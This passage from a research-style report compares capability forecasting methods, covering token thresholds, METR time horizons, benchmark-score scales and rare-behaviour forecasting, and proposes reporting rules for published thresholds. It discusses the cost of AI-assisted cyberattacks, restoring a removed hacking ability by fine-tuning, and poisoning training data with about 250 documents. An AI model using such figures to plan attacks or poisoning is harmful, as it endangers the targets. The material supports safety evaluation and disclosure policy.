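Howe's experiments ran on a single consumer graphics card and tested one simple ability whose internal mechanism researchers already understood. For most dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out a long cyberattack, nobody knows of an equivalent precursor. A frontier developer also usually trains each large model only once, so it has no group of seeds for setting the interval and no blocked runs for measuring false alarms. Howe thinks developers could in principle train blocked models at any scale by removing the data a capability needs. For a long cyberattack, they would first have to identify that data, and they could tell whether the ability was really absent only after post-training the model and giving it a large token budget.

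## Do thresholds forecast dangerous capabilities better than fixed-budget scores?

No published study seems to have tested this directly. A fair test would give both methods the same models and the same money, then check their forecasts against events. METR's taxonomy of capability measures defines both methods but does not test how well either one forecasts. The available evidence is limited to arguments and the track records of forecasts that different people made for different purposes. Together, these suggest that scores better predict when a capability will first appear, while thresholds better predict how soon it will become cheap afterwards.

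### Before and after the first success

A threshold can keep falling after a score has reached its maximum. A successor to the two Astra models could not beat their perfect score on AISI's Zero Energy network, but it might need fewer tokens to achieve it.

A threshold can also be converted into the price of an attack. Suppose an attack needs 80 million tokens at $5 per million, so each attempt costs $400. If the threshold halves every six months and the token price stays the same, an attempt will cost $25 in two years. A success rate measured only at 80 million tokens can't be used to predict when someone with $25 could afford the attack.

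These advantages begin only when some model succeeds. If five successive models all fail at 100 million tokens, the experimenter gets the same censored threshold five times, "more than 100 million", and has no trend to extrapolate. A score that gives credit for partial progress can rise throughout that period. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, each with the same chance of success, and ends at the first failure:

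| Chance of success per step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |

A forecaster who saw the step count rise from 8.7 to 15.3 would have good reason to expect frequent complete attacks soon. On the real 32-step attack, "The Last Ones", this formula would have predicted complete attacks somewhat too early. It gives a model that averages 16 steps a 22% chance of finishing, but the model with that average had not finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, for which the formula gives 46%, and finished 3 runs in 10. The later steps are probably harder than the early ones, so a forecast from partial progress needs to allow for that.

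Measuring thresholds can also take a lot of compute. Fifteen failed runs at 100 million tokens each use 1.5 billion tokens and yield only a lower bound. Strict success criteria require more testing. METR (2026) estimates that finding the length of task at which a model is 99% reliable would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task length. The share of faulty tasks would have to be far below 1%, because otherwise every model might top out at 98% and have an estimated length of zero.

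The target success rate is also arbitrary, since there is no reason to set the danger point at 50% rather than 40%. But forecasters who use fixed-budget scores also have to choose a target before they can predict a date.

### When cheap runs give a warning

The objection about censoring is weaker if short, cheap runs occasionally succeed long before the capability becomes reliable. Whether they do depends on how steeply the success rate rises with the budget. Take the S-shaped curve used earlier to fit success rates:

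p(x) = 1 / (1 + (h / x)ᵏ)

Here h is the budget at which the success rate is 50%, and k is the steepness. Suppose h is 1,024 million tokens and a tester can use 6,400 million tokens in total. The tester could do 6,400 runs of 1 million tokens or 100 runs of 64 million.

If k is 1, a short run succeeds once in 1,025 attempts and a long one once in 17, so the short runs yield about 6.2 successes and the long ones about 5.9. If k is 2, the expected number of successes falls to 0.006 for the short runs and 0.4 for the long ones. When x is far below h, the expected number of successes from a total budget B is roughly

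B × xᵏ⁻¹ / hᵏ

When k is 1, x drops out of the formula, so run length makes no difference. Longer runs make better use of the budget when k is above 1, and shorter runs do when k is below 1.

Suppose an attacker can use up to 64 million tokens per attempt. As models improve, h falls, and once it reaches 64 million the attacker succeeds in half of attempts. The table shows how far h must fall before each plan has a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

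| Steepness k | 6,400 runs of 1 million tokens | 100 runs of 64 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,140 million | 2,100 million |
| 2 | 46 million | 370 million |
| 3 | 13 million | 205 million |

If h halves every four months, both plans give about 20 months' warning when k is 1. When k is 2, the long runs give 10 months' warning, but the short runs are likely to first succeed about two months after the attacker can succeed half the time. When k is 3, the long runs give less than seven months' warning, and the short runs are about nine months too late.

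The tester also can't learn the steepness from a single budget. Six successes in 6,400 short runs fit a curve with k = 1 and h = 1,024 million tokens as well as they fit one with k = 2 and h = 32 million tokens. At 64 million tokens, the success rate would be 6% on the first curve and 80% on the second, so a few runs at a larger budget would distinguish the two curves.

Real curves for single tasks seem fairly steep, as Jorgensen and colleagues found, so low-budget runs of one attack give poor warning. A range of related tasks, from easy to very hard, should give earlier warning because models will solve the easier ones first. AISI lists whether lower-budget runs can predict performance at high budgets as an open question, and is developing methods to make such predictions.

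### Time horizons depend on the token budget

The best-known forecasts of AI capabilities use time horizons, which Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times per task and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. In a simple version, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time T is

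p(T) = 1 / (1 + (T / H)ᵝ)

H is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time, and β is the steepness. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

A time horizon is thus a threshold in task length, measured in hours of human work. It is a fixed-budget result rather than a minimum-resource threshold, because the model's token budget stays the same while the tasks get longer. Kwa, West and colleagues tried to keep the budget from affecting the results by setting token limits high enough for success rates to level off, and METR still checks whether each model had enough tokens.

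AISI has shown how much the budget matters when success rates have not levelled off. It estimated 80% horizons on its narrow cyber tasks, treating runs that hit the token cap as censored. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon of the best current models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, and that of one recent model from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

In both cases, 20 times as many tokens produced a six- or sevenfold increase in the horizon. According to AISI's power law for the fewest tokens a task requires, the horizon should have risen 20- to 70-fold if tokens were the only constraint. Many of the longer tasks must therefore be hard for other reasons too.

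For models released in the past year, AISI's trend is also about 60% steeper at a cap of 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gain more from a large budget. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months at the lower cap. A trend 60% steeper would mean a doubling every 2.9 months.

Small differences in method can then become large differences in forecast dates. For example, the 80% horizon might be projected forward to 20 hours, about the time "The Last Ones" would take a human expert. Starting from the low-cap estimate of 2 hours and doubling every 4.7 months, it would get there in almost 16 months. Starting from 14 hours and doubling every 2.9 months, it would take about six weeks. The example is rough because the 4.7-month figure covers a longer period than the comparison of trends, but someone who relied on the low cap would still expect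 the milestone more than a year too late.

### How time-horizon forecasts have turned out

The 50% horizon has grown faster than the original seven-month doubling time predicted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour, so at that rate the best models would have reached about 8 hours by November 2026. METR published an update that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means 40 hours, the forecast was too low by a factor of five.

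The first paper had also identified a possible speed-up in 2024, to one doubling every four months. Extrapolating at that rate would have given about 37 hours, very close to the result, but it was hard for forecasters to know which trend to trust.

The same difficulty arose in January 2026, when METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the trend. The table shows the horizons that three of METR's doubling times would predict one year after Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 and had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes.

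| Models used for the trend | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| 2023 to 2025 | 131 days | 36 hours |
| 2024 to 2025 | 89 days | 89 hours |

The middle forecast was good, and each of the others was off by a factor of about two. But the starting point was also uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, which alone would widen the middle forecast to a range of 19 to 82 hours. In March, METR (2026) corrected an analysis error that had inflated the horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones. The correction cut the recent figures by up to 20%.

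Experts who used their judgement to adjust the trend have forecast both too low and too high. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By March, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours and she had raised her guess to over 100 hours, as she recounts in Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The November figure is well above her first forecast and well below her second.

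Other forecasts expected faster progress than occurred. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls reasonably compelling arguments that horizons might reach 8 hours by August 2025. METR initially estimated a horizon of 2.3 hours for GPT-5, which was released that month, and later revised the estimate to 3.6 hours. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, predicted many quantities. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%.

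The growth rate of time horizons seems more trustworthy than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At four months per doubling, that would move the forecast date for any target by about five months. The reanalysis could not test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, which could also distort the doubling time. The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's new set shortened it from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023.

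A tenfold increase in the length of tasks a model can complete does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models moved through the easier range at around the time the trend seemed to speed up, so some of the apparent acceleration may reflect the tasks rather than the models.

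Like scores, time horizons have a ceiling, set by the longest tasks in the test. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR estimated Mythos Preview's horizon as "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, because only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long. METR added longer tasks for the November update, but the work-week figure is still less certain than the earlier ones.

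An accurate forecast of the horizon can also mislead people about practical ability, because a 40-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI can do any 40-hour job. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons that others had inferred from benchmark scores with data on how AI performs inside two companies. The inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Everyday research is messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic marking. A cyberattack gives clearer feedback than most research, so the gap may be smaller there.

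### Forecasts built on scores

Scores have one great practical advantage for forecasting, which is that thousands of them already exist. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into one scale. Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how quickly the score rises with capability. A model scores 50% when C equals D. Easy benchmarks distinguish between weak models and hard benchmarks distinguish between strong ones, so the combined scale does not hit a ceiling when any single benchmark does. This resolves the objection that scores eventually reach a maximum, as long as researchers keep adding harder benchmarks.

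On this scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Ho and colleagues also found that capability predicts the logarithm of METR's time horizon well (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). They convert one to the other with

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

This lets us compare a forecast from scores with the forecasts from time horizons. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a capability of 2.65. Adding 0.55 units a year gives 3.36 by November 2026, which converts to a time horizon of 41 hours. The interval for the growth rate gives 26 to 73 hours. The forecast from scores was about as accurate as the best of the three horizon trends.

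One correct forecast is weak evidence, especially one calculated after the event. The conversion formula was also derived from METR's time horizons, so the two methods are not independent. Still, the result suggests that ordinary benchmark scores contain much of the information in time horizons. It is not evidence about minimum-token thresholds, because both forecasts predict performance at a fixed budget.

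Ho and colleagues' own backtest was less successful. Using only data up to September 2024, their method slightly underestimated progress over the following year, because reasoning models arrived soon afterwards and improved faster. They chose that date as a hard case. They also simulated a sudden doubling in the rate of progress to test how soon their method would detect it. Under moderate noise it took two to three months, but the method also gave a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration.

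A forecast that assumes constant progress, whether it uses scores or thresholds, will predict capabilities too late if progress speeds up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't easily check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

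Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested six ways of predicting benchmark scores. They divided 38 models into four groups by release date, then fitted each method to the earlier groups and predicted the best scores in the next. Some methods predicted scores directly from release date or training compute. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, then converted it to a benchmark score. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in percentage points, averaged over six benchmarks.

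| General measure of ability | Predicted from release date | Predicted from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct prediction) | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Summary of scores on other benchmarks | 8.2 | 10.5 |
| Elo rating from users' votes between pairs of answers | 9.5 | 19.7 |

Release date worked better than training compute when combined with either general measure, probably because it also reflects improvements in methods. These errors apply to short forecasts, since some test periods lasted only two months.

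Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and Elo ratings to predict when agents would reach high scores on three benchmarks. SWE-Bench Verified tests agents on real software problems, Cybench on hacking exercises, and RE-Bench on AI research tasks, where a score of 1 matches human experts.

| Target | Central forecast | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-Bench Verified | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
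| 90% on Cybench | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| Score of 1 on RE-Bench | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

These intervals show that a modest error in a score can mean a large error in a date. The central forecast for SWE-Bench Verified rises from 87% in January 2026 to 90% around March, or about 1.5 points a month. At that rate, an error of 9.5 points shifts the date by about six months.

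Elicitation mattered even more. The SWE-Bench Verified forecast in the table uses the best published results, which came from agents with better tools and often more computation. Pimpale and colleagues also tested models with a simple agent limited to 2 million tokens and 50 messages per run. Using those results moved the central forecast for the same target almost two years later, to January 2028. They warn that even their high forecasts might be too cautious, because they did not model gains from inference compute. A score forecast is therefore limited by the budget used to produce the scores, just as AISI's horizons were at the low cap.

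### Forecasting rare behaviours

The most direct evidence that researchers can forecast a threshold before reaching it comes from work on rare behaviours. A developer may test a model with a thousand questions and see no harmful answer, then release it to users who ask millions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) predicts how many queries are needed for at least one to reliably produce a rare behaviour.

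Their method depends on measuring how close each query came. For every test query, they estimate the probability p that the model's answer will show the behaviour, even if that probability is tiny. They then look at how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries:

1. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p).
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the number of queries needed, on average, to find one that high.
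3. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

To see what the straight line implies, suppose the most dangerous query in 100 works once in a million attempts, and the most dangerous in 1,000 works once in a thousand. The exponent of the success rate has halved, from −6 to −3, and the method assumes it will halve again with every further tenfold increase in queries. The most dangerous query in 10,000 would then work 3% of the time, and the most dangerous in 100,000 would work 18% of the time. The threshold at which the most dangerous query works half the time would be about 2 million queries, even though no query in the original thousand worked more than once in a thousand attempts.

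Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, was wrong by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method, and underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a model look safer than it is.

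They also predicted how often a query would exceed a set probability, such as 50%, when none or almost none in the sample had. This amounts to forecasting a censored threshold in the number of queries. The typical error was a factor of six or seven, compared with 2,000 or more for the simpler method. For multiple-choice questions testing whether models would choose misaligned actions, such as seeking power, the typical error was a factor of 11.

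Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked whether they contained useful instructions. They predicted whether any query would produce such instructions more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases.

The method assumes that later queries will resemble the test queries. Attackers who adapt their approach after failing would break that assumption. The largest forecasts also covered only about 1,000 times as many queries as the sample, whereas a popular model may receive billions of queries.

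This success is evidence for combining the two approaches. Jones and colleagues predict a threshold, but they predict it from a continuous score for every query. If they had recorded only successes and failures, most samples would have contained no successes and the threshold would have been censored. Snell and colleagues' forecasts and Howe's alarms also relied on signals that changed before the ability appeared. For an agent attempting a cyberattack, the nearest equivalent is the number of steps completed, which is a cruder measure than the probability of a harmful answer.

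### A test that would settle the question

A fair comparison would start with about 100 tasks that no existing model can complete, each with intermediate steps that an automatic marker can check. The organisers would define onset in advance, for example as the release date of the first model to succeed in at least 5 of 10 runs with 100 million tokens each. Two teams would then receive the same models and the same total number of tokens, with failed runs counted in full:

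- The threshold team would try several budgets, use any successes on easier versions of the tasks to fit curves like the one above, and extrapolate the fall in h.
- The score team would run every model at one budget, record how many steps it completed, and extrapolate the rise.

Each team would register a range of likely onset dates for every task before the organisers tested any new models. Neither team would have had access to those models. Comparing both teams' forecasts with a third, based only on how quickly models had become able to do earlier tasks, would show whether either team's measurements improved the predictions.

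The organisers would compare the number of months between predicted and actual onset, and the share of false alarms, meaning tasks for which a team gave at least an 80% chance of onset within six months but onset did not occur. Both measures are necessary because a team that always predicted onset next month would never be late. For tasks still unsolved at the end, the organisers should judge each forecast by the probability the team had given to onset after that point. Dropping these tasks would favour the team that expected faster progress.

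If one team's dates were closer on 65% of tasks, the organisers would need about 85 independent tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. But one strong new model may solve 20 tasks at once, which provides much less information than 20 separate onsets. The test would therefore have to cover many releases and might take two years. AISI and METR could run a quicker version on their stored results by withholding later models' results from the forecasters. However, forecasters who know how fast AI has progressed may pick whichever method fits that progress, so the quicker version would be better for refining the methods than for choosing between them.

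The organisers should also include tasks that models can already complete with 100 million tokens, and ask both teams when 1 million will be enough. Thresholds ought to do best on these tasks, because the threshold team would have a series of measured, falling thresholds, while scores at 100 million tokens would already be close to 100%. If the threshold team lost even on these tasks, evaluators would have little reason to measure thresholds for forecasting.

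## What should a published threshold state?

Forecasters can compare thresholds from different laboratories only if the laboratories measure and report them the same way. Three machine-learning contests already rank entrants by how long they take to reach a fixed target, and their organisers have had to write rules against results that look better than they are.

### Rules from three contests

MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* describes an industry consortium's contest between computer systems, scored by how long each takes to train a given model to a given quality, such as 72% accuracy at predicting hidden words. Training time depends partly on the seed, so entrants repeat each benchmark a set number of times, drop the fastest and slowest runs, and average the rest. This prevents anyone from winning with one lucky seed. Dell Technologies' *MLPerf training introduction* lists the minimum number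 of runs for an earlier version of the contest, from 3 for a large language model, where only the middle run counts, to 40 for medical image segmentation. Averages still vary by very roughly 2.5% on image tasks and 5% on others, so a 1% lead is weak evidence that one system is faster.

A chip maker could also win by finding training settings that need fewer passes through the data, even if its chips were no faster. To prevent this, everyone in the division meant for comparing hardware trains the same model. According to the chip maker AMD, entrants on one recent benchmark could adjust only three settings, and their runs had to behave like a set of reference runs. If a run needs fewer passes than the reference, MLCommons scales its time up in proportion. For example, if the reference takes 40 passes and an entrant finishes in 36 passes and 90 minutes, the result counts as 100 minutes.

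MLPerf measures time rather than computation, and one can fall while the other rises. In MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Supplemental Discussion* (2026), the cloud company CoreWeave reports training the DeepSeek-V3 model to the target in 5.54 minutes on 2,048 processors and 2.02 minutes on 8,192. The faster run used more total processor time, 276 hours compared with 189.

AlgoPerf, also run by MLCommons, fixes the hardware and compares training algorithms on eight tasks. Its rules deal mainly with uncounted tuning, since an entrant could spend weeks finding the best settings for each task and then report only the short final run. MLCommons' *AlgoPerf* describes two ways to prevent this. Under "external tuning", each algorithm can try a few settings in parallel, and the fastest counts. Under "self-tuning", all tuning for a task must happen during the timed run.

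*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first competition. External tuning allowed five settings per task, so one scored hour can represent up to five machine-hours. The algorithm Schedule Free AdamW came second under those rules. Its self-tuning version won the self-tuning ranking but would have come eighth against the externally tuned entries.

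The organisers repeated everything with five seeds and used the median time, counting a missed target as infinite. On one image task, three algorithms, including the eventual external-tuning winner, reached the target in only one or two of the five repetitions. Their median time was therefore infinite, and they got no valid time for that task. Kasimbeg and colleagues also calculated average speed-ups by treating each miss as a success at the time limit. On that measure, an algorithm with valid times on only four of the eight tasks came third.

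The NanoGPT speedrun has the simplest rules, which Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues (2024) set out in *Modded-NanoGPT*. Entrants train a small language model on eight H100 processors until its average error at predicting web text falls to 3.28 or below. The organisers took this target from Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2, which took 45 minutes. Entrants may not change the training or test data, which keeps the target fixed. One run finished in 2.77 minutes by dividing the text into tokens differently, but the organisers did not count it as an official record.

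Entrants must also submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 1%, that their average error meets the target. djdumpling (2026), in *modded nanoGPT WR*, describes an attempt to shorten the record run from 1,440 training steps to 1,410. The shorter run saved 1.6 seconds, but ten repetitions averaged 3.28316, which missed the target. After a small change to the network, ten runs averaged 3.27865 with a standard deviation of 0.00105. The usual test statistic is

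t = (3.28 − average error) / (standard deviation / √number of runs)

This gives 4.1, above the roughly 2.8 needed to pass with ten runs. Ten runs of the old record on the same machine averaged 3.27941 with a larger spread, which gives only 1.3. With so small a margin, passing would take about 36 runs.

The organisers waived this test for changes that only make the same calculations run faster. They later learned that records 23 and 24, and probably 22 and 25, had an average error of 3.281. If those runs varied as much as djdumpling's repetitions of the later record, about a quarter of them would have met the target, and there would have been a 94% chance that at least one run in ten did. Jordan and colleagues let the records stand because they suspected a change of their own had caused the problem.

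The definition of the resource can change too. After the organisers changed what they timed and updated the software, record 21's time rose from 2.933 to 3.014 minutes with the same training method. Record 22, at 2.990 minutes, is faster than the new time but slower than the old one.

The speedrun does not count the search that led to a record. METR (2026) points out that the list of records omits failed attempts and that nobody has disclosed how much compute the AI agents behind four of the records used. In one search, Prime Intellect, an AI company, used about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours of processor time to cut a speedrun record from 2,990 steps to 2,930.

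### What a safety report needs

Contest entrants want low thresholds, but a developer testing its own model for a dangerous ability may prefer a high one because it makes the model look safe. Safety reports should therefore reverse some contest rules. AlgoPerf limits how much entrants can tune, whereas a safety report should show that the tester tuned enough. Dropping the fastest run is fair in a contest between chip makers, but in a test for a dangerous ability it could discard the only run in which the ability appeared.

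SPEC, which publishes processor benchmarks, holds that a result is meaningful only if the tester states the conditions, and the same applies to a published threshold. SPEC also lets testers run each benchmark twice instead of three times, but then the slower run counts. A safety tester with only two estimates of the threshold for a dangerous behaviour could likewise report the lower, more cautious one.

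A published threshold should come with:

- The target, the reason for it, and whether the tester chose it before seeing results. Otherwise the tester could pick a target that the model just misses.
- The success criterion over seeds, and the number of successes and runs at each budget. The tester should fix the number of runs in advance, because someone who can keep adding runs can stop at a favourable moment.
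- Both ends of the bracket. The smallest budget that succeeded may be far above the true threshold.
- The largest budget tried, if nothing succeeded. The result should read "more than 100 million tokens", for example, rather than "not capable".
- The resources spent on search and tuning, including failed runs, for each model separately.
- The feedback, tools and number of answers the model was allowed, and what counts towards the budget. McFadyen and colleagues, for instance, count a model's input, output and reasoning tokens but not those of the model that marks its answers.
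- The whole score curve, where the tester can afford it.

### One result reported in two ways

Suppose two developers each train a model to remove its hacking ability, and a tester tries to restore that ability in both models by fine-tuning. The short version of the tester's report reads: "Hacking ability returned in Model A after 1,000 training examples but did not return in Model B." A reader would probably conclude that B is safer, that nobody can restore A's ability with only a few hundred examples, and that an attack costs as much as one training run, say $50.

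The full version would change most of this:

| Item | Full report | Effect on the conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Solve 30 of 60 hacking tasks, a mark set in advance because Model A solved 36 before the removal | "Returned" means most of the ability, not all |
| Criterion over seeds | At least 1 of 5 seeds passes; 2 did at 1,000 examples | An attacker may need several tries |
| Bracket | 0 of 5 seeds passed at 100 examples | A few hundred examples may be enough |
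| Largest budget that failed | For Model B, 500 examples | B's threshold may be lower than A's |
| Search | 12 learning rates for A, then 5 new seeds at the best one; only the default rate for B | The attack on A costs more, and B had a weaker test |
| Feedback | The model learns whether each break-in worked | None, because a real intruder would know too |
| Score curve for A | Median of 9 tasks solved with 100 examples, 27 with 1,000 and 35 with 10,000 | With a pass mark of 25, most seeds would have passed at 1,000 |

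A's threshold is between 100 and 1,000 examples, and B's is above 500, so the tester can't say which is higher. Even the lower end of A's range is uncertain, because five failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 45%.

The cost estimate changes in the other direction. An attacker who had to repeat the search would spend $600 trying the 12 learning rates. At a success rate of two in five, the attacker would then need 2.5 more runs on average, for a total of $725. That success rate is more credible because the tester used new seeds after choosing the learning rate, much as METR's reruns made its agents' speedups more credible. To compare the models fairly, the tester would have to give B the same search and the same range of training examples.

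### Full curves and minimum informative budgets

When the resource is tokens, measuring a full curve takes little more compute than measuring a score at the highest budget, but runs at that budget can use a lot of compute. The main experiment by McFadyen and colleagues covered 398 tasks and six models, with ten runs of each combination, or 23,880 runs. If every run had reached its cap, they would have used about 329 billion tokens. Many runs stopped early, and those with feedback ended at the first fully correct answer, so failed runs usually use the most tokens.

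Thresholds in training data or training compute take more compute to measure. Scoring the AlgoPerf entries took about 49,240 hours on machines with eight processors each, or more than five years on a single machine. Kasimbeg and colleagues think three repetitions would be enough instead of five, which would save 40%. Evaluations of research agents also take a lot of compute, because the agents train models as part of the task. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs across 18 models, some lasting up to eight days on eight processors. If all of them had lasted that long, they would have used 235,000 processor-hours. A tester without enough compute to measure a curve can at least publish the bracket and one result well above it.

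AISI's planned "minimum informative budgets" would set the highest budget at the point where the model's reach (the set of tasks it can solve) stops growing. AISI also reports reach and reliability at different budgets, so readers can tell a weak model from one that had too few tokens. Its announcement of the plan gave no numerical rule.

A simple rule might be to stop when doubling the budget doesn't increase the number of tasks solved. Suppose a model solves 31 of 50 tasks with 10 million tokens, 36 with 20 million, and 38 with either 40 million or 80 million. Its minimum informative budget would be 40 million tokens. This budget is itself a minimum-resource threshold, and it is censored if the number of tasks solved is still growing at the largest budget tried, meaning that only a lower bound is known.

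Such a rule could stop too early if the test has a gap between short and long tasks. For example, every model needed at least 30 million tokens on "The Last Ones". If a test combined it with tasks needing less than 10 million, reach would be flat between 10 and 20 million tokens and then rise again. Adding tasks of intermediate length would reduce this risk. The rule could also miss gains in reliability, because a model that already solves a task in two runs out of five may solve it in all five with more tokens. Newer models gain more from large budgets, so AISI would also need to recalculate the minimum for each generation.

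### Should testers publish thresholds for harmful acts?

A threshold for a harmful act may help attackers as well as defenders. Someone who assumed an attack would cost millions of dollars might try it after reading that it costs $200.

A published threshold helps attackers more when they couldn't easily find it themselves. If the resource is tokens, they can let a model run until it succeeds or their money runs out, so the threshold mainly helps them decide whether to start. In data poisoning, however, attackers must plant their documents before training and may wait months to see whether the attack worked. Souly and colleagues' finding that 250 documents were enough could save them a failed attempt.

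Anthropic, which took part in that study, addressed this objection when it announced the results in 2025. It argued that publication helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders can inspect the data and the trained model after the attacker has chosen the poisoned documents. It also argued that an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the training data, rather than knowing how many documents to use. Neither argument fully applies to cyberattacks, where the attacker can adapt after each failure.

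Defenders also need the low end of the score curve to judge who could misuse a model. McFadyen and colleagues note that low budgets show what people with few resources could do, and high budgets show what well-funded groups could. AISI's published figure of 30 million tokens is for a simulated network it built, so the figure does not tell anyone how to break into a real one.

Testers can usually publish a threshold without the prompts, training examples or attack steps that produced it. In the invented report, they could say that they tried 12 learning rates without naming the one that worked, and give the details to the developer and the government. Outsiders could not repeat the experiment, though. Testers can also reveal less by publishing a wide range instead of an exact figure, and "between 100 and 1,000 examples" is precise enough for most policy decisions.

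If even the rough figure would encourage attacks, testers can tell the developer first and publish after a fix, as security researchers often do with software flaws. This works best when the developer controls access to the model, because a fix will not change copies of the parameters that people have already downloaded.
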